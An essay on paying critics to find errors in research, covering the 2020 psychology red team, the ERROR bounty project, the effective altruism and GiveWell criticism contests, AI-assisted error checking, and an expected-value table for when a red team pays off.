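In 2020 Nicholas Coles and three co-authors volunteered a psychology manuscript they were about to submit to a journal for red-teaming. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) report in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* that the organisers advertised for critics, received 22 responses, and randomly selected five people to cover different kinds of expertise, including statistics and computer code. Each critic received $200 and had three weeks to look for errors anywhere in the project, with full access to its data, code and materials.

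The critics filed 107 reports. Arslan, a neutral arbiter, read them alongside the authors' responses and found 18 distinct critical issues, about one for every six reports. The organisers gave $100 to charity for each major issue that might invalidate a conclusion, $20 for each minor problem with reproducing the results, and $10 for each issue that was easy to fix. Of the five major issues, two were previously unknown limitations of the experiment's key manipulation. The others concerned the calculation of how many participants the study needed, a misreported statistical test, and missing information about the sample.

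The donations came to $660, so the exercise cost $1,660, or $332 per major error. That doesn't count the time the organisers, Arslan and the manuscript's authors put in.

Coles and his co-authors held back the manuscript and began a new study to address some of the problems. Authors rarely respond so strongly to critiques in top-ranked journals, but these authors had asked for criticism and had not yet published the work. Nobody showed the same manuscript to unpaid commenters, so we can't tell how many of the five errors a thread would have caught. Lakens and Tiokhin concluded only that a red team is feasible. Ideally, they would have one join a project at the start, when researchers can still redesign the experiment.

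### Paying to check published papers

Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, thinks science relies too much on luck to find errors. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* gives the example of a study by the economists Reinhart and Rogoff, whose mistakes might never have been found if someone named Herndon had not tried to reproduce the results.

In 2024 Elson and colleagues launched ERROR, which pays specialists to check influential papers, mainly in psychology. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, investigators get a basic fee and a further payment that depends on how serious their findings are. Authors must agree to the check and to act on it where necessary, and they also receive money if their paper proves reliable.

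Russell Poldrack of Stanford did the first check, on a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa. Wessel had reviewed earlier studies and found that about 40% of them used unsuitable settings for a common test of self-control. Poldrack checked a tenth of those studies and found some miscopied values, a few overlooked papers and a coding mistake in one figure. None of this affected the results. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Wessel then had trainees recheck every study, who found more mistakes but also introduced new ones. The journal's editor decided the paper didn't need a correction.

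Unlike an empty thread, this result is informative, because readers know who looked and which part he checked.

In January 2025, ERROR announced the project's most serious finding. Will Lowe had found a major error in a 2018 paper linking police use of lethal force to regional racial bias. The error affected a core conclusion, and ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction. The authors discussed the finding openly, and other researchers praised them for it.

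Elson wrote in *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that ERROR had published four reviews by July 2025. One major error in four papers is very weak evidence about how common such errors are in the wider literature. Even if the papers were a random sample, the true share with major errors could be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%, and the sample wasn't random, because authors can refuse to be reviewed.

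Elson planned about 100 ERROR reviews over four years. In Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR*, recorded when the plan was for 250 reviews, Mark Hahnel asked who would pay for such checks on a larger scale. At his figure of 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, checking the two million papers published in a year would cost two billion francs. ERROR avoids this problem by checking only influential papers, so it would also ignore most of the posts that get no comments.

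### Prizes for criticism

A contest can attract far more critics than a red team has, but its sponsor has less control over what they examine. In 2022, *Announcing a contest* set aside $100,000 for criticism of the effective altruism movement. The organisers eventually awarded $120,000 to 31 of 341 entries. The top prizes went to a critique of the charity evaluator GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, a review of an influential AI forecast, and an essay on population ethics. At least two judges scored each entry, which is better coverage than most forum posts get, although a score doesn't guarantee a close reading.

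One judge read 170 entries and wrote in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that they contained dozens of new points, but most people repeated old ones, some dating back to 2011. Almost all the academic papers addressed a seriously outdated version of the movement. The judge also thought the contest had led people to present mere disagreements and small improvements as "capital-c Criticisms", which made them sound more hostile than they were.

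GiveWell ran its own contest, Change Our Mind, later that year and kept a clearer record of the results. It received 49 entries and paid two first prizes of $20,000, eight prizes of $5,000, and $500 to each of the other 39, for a total of $99,500. A researcher there divided the entries into 100 suggestions and tracked what GiveWell planned to do about each.

One of the two winning entries proposed changes to the analysis of a water chlorination programme, and GiveWell expected its estimate to change by roughly 5 to 10%. The other pointed out that funding whatever has the highest estimated value tends to favour programmes with uncertain estimates, because those are more likely to be far too high. GiveWell had known about this problem but had never fully dealt with it. It did not expect the contest to change which charities it recommended.

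GiveWell paid a further $20,000 for the critique that had inspired the contest. In July 2022, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute had argued that the benefits of treating children for worms fade over time, while GiveWell's model kept them constant. GiveWell expected the correction to lower its estimate by 10 to 30% and calculated that it would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding.

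By GiveWell's own figures, a critique it had not commissioned mattered more than the winning entry on water. This is encouraging for open criticism, but GiveWell had published its calculations in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and few speculative posts are that detailed.

### What the sponsor leaves out

Sponsors may also discourage the criticism they most need. Mowshowitz made this objection in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which was an entry in the contest. The organisers wanted to reward entries that changed the judges' minds, but also said they would look for qualities such as being constructive and focused. Mowshowitz took this as an instruction to criticise the movement's tactics but not its basic assumptions, and listed 21 of those assumptions. The essay won $1,000. Another forum user counted only four of the 31 winning entries as criticisms a sceptical outsider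 might make of the movement.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the organisers announced the winners. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to the movement, and a forum user understood that FTX had also funded the contest (*Prizes for EA red teaming*). An essay about the conflicts of interest that such donors create had won nothing, though one judge publicly recommended it afterwards. A commenter on the winners' announcement had asked why the movement showed so little interest in where Bankman-Fried's money came from. The commenter had no proof of wrongdoing and the question didn't expose the fraud, but the commenter could raise it without anyone approving the topic first.

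The judge who read 170 entries responded to the general complaint by saying that fundamental criticism works slowly, changing people over about three years without their remembering where the idea came from. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because people wouldn't credit a useless essay with changing them either.

A later contest gives some evidence that judges will reward people who disagree with them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, awarded first prizes of $50,000 for essays challenging its views on AI. In a comment under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a representative wrote that the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder, but hadn't changed the judges' views much. Michael Nielsen, whose critique won $5,000 in the EA contest, suggested adding a second panel of strong opponents of the movement. Comparing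 the two panels' choices would show which criticisms the first panel had undervalued.

The choice of critics needs similar protection. Wessel had been at college with Elson, and together they picked the paper for ERROR's first check. ERROR no longer lets authors nominate their own papers or reviewers. Drawing critics at random from qualified volunteers, as in the 2020 red team, also makes it harder to choose friendly ones.

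### Trivial errors and floods of reports

Paying the same amount for every error would encourage critics to report misprints. A graded scale reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it. On the 2020 scale, ten easy fixes were worth as much as one major error. The organisers' flat fee also helped. The critics said that the donations hadn't motivated them much and that they were happy to find problems for decent pay.

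Leslie McIntosh of Digital Science disliked the term "bounty hunter" because it makes honest mistakes sound like crimes. ERROR partly addresses this objection by paying authors whose work holds up. A commenter on Gelman's blog suspected that authors would plant errors and split the reward with a friend. Elson replied that such authors would have to hope the paper became influential years later, for a few thousand francs.

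AI has created a more serious problem for software bounties by increasing the number of reports, and research bounties may soon have the same problem. The software company Cosmos Labs reported a 900% increase in submissions, to between 20 and 50 a day, with increases in both valid and invalid reports (Dataconomy's *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (2026)). The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped accepting new reports that spring, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* (2026). When there are that many reports, the arbiter's time may cost more than the rewards.

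AI can also do some of the checking before anyone hires a critic. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI systems on economics papers that evaluate government policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of errors, but by July 2026 the best system found 99% when each paper contained a single error. The lowest price for finding half the errors had fallen about 90-fold in a year. Systems did worse when a paper had several errors, and their confidence scores were too unreliable to show when a person should check. If AI does the first check, paid critics could concentrate on assumptions that it may accept too readily.

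### Timing and the right to publish

The Unjournal commissions evaluations of research and publishes them without running a journal. In 2025 it aimed to pay evaluators an average of $450. It can choose work that has appeared only on a forum, but it has to select it quickly enough for the evaluation to be useful.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued on the EA Forum that reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding successful answers, was far less efficient than the earlier stage of training and might be near its effective limit. Ord estimated this from the slopes of companies' charts with numbers missing from their axes. Six months later, The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) asked advisers whether the argument was still worth evaluating. Nobody had independently audited Ord's calculations, but newer research suggested that the limits depended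 on the training method, and David Manheim had published a critique.

The organisers asked whether to check only Ord's calculations or review all the evidence, whether to publish full ratings or a quick post, and whether Ord should take part. An author can correct misreadings early but may also influence the verdict. One solution is to have evaluators write down their findings before they see the author's reply, then publish both. Manheim was among those invited to the discussion, so The Unjournal also had to consider whether someone who had already criticised the argument should help evaluate it.

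Critics who need a sponsor's private information have to negotiate what they may publish. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it can't veto reports by six METR staff with employee-like access, but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its four outside assessors publish independently, although it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Commenters don't have to negotiate, but they see only what the company has made public.

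### When a red team is worth the money

Suppose a charity will use a forecast to decide how to spend its money. All the numbers in this example are invented. The forecast has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a thread has a 40% chance of finding that flaw before the charity decides. A red team costs $5,000 and would find half of the flaws that the thread misses. An undetected flaw would waste $100,000. The red team's expected saving is

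0.3 × (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 × $100,000 = $9,000,

so it is worth hiring. The answer changes with the circumstances:

| Invented case | Thread finds the flaw | Red team finds it if the thread doesn't | Harm if nobody does | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post | 40% | 50% | $100,000 | $9,000 |
| Obscure post | 5% | 50% | $100,000 | $14,250 |
| Famous post | 90% | 50% | $100,000 | $1,500 |
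| Famous post with higher stakes | 90% | 50% | $1,000,000 | $15,000 |
| Ordinary post, critics with the readers' blind spots | 40% | 20% | $100,000 | $3,600 |

The red team isn't worth its $5,000 cost in the third and fifth cases. If a cheap AI check caught half the flaws beforehand, the red team would save only $4,500 in the first case, slightly less than it costs.

The harm is usually the hardest number to estimate. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues include the money spent on further grants for research that builds on a flawed paper, and the better ideas that nobody pursues as a result. With the chances in the first case, a $5,000 red team is worth hiring only if an undetected flaw would do more than about $56,000 of harm. For a post with lower stakes, the author could pay one outside critic $200. A critic who would find 20% of the flaws the thread misses is worth that fee if an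 undetected flaw would do more than about $5,600 of harm.
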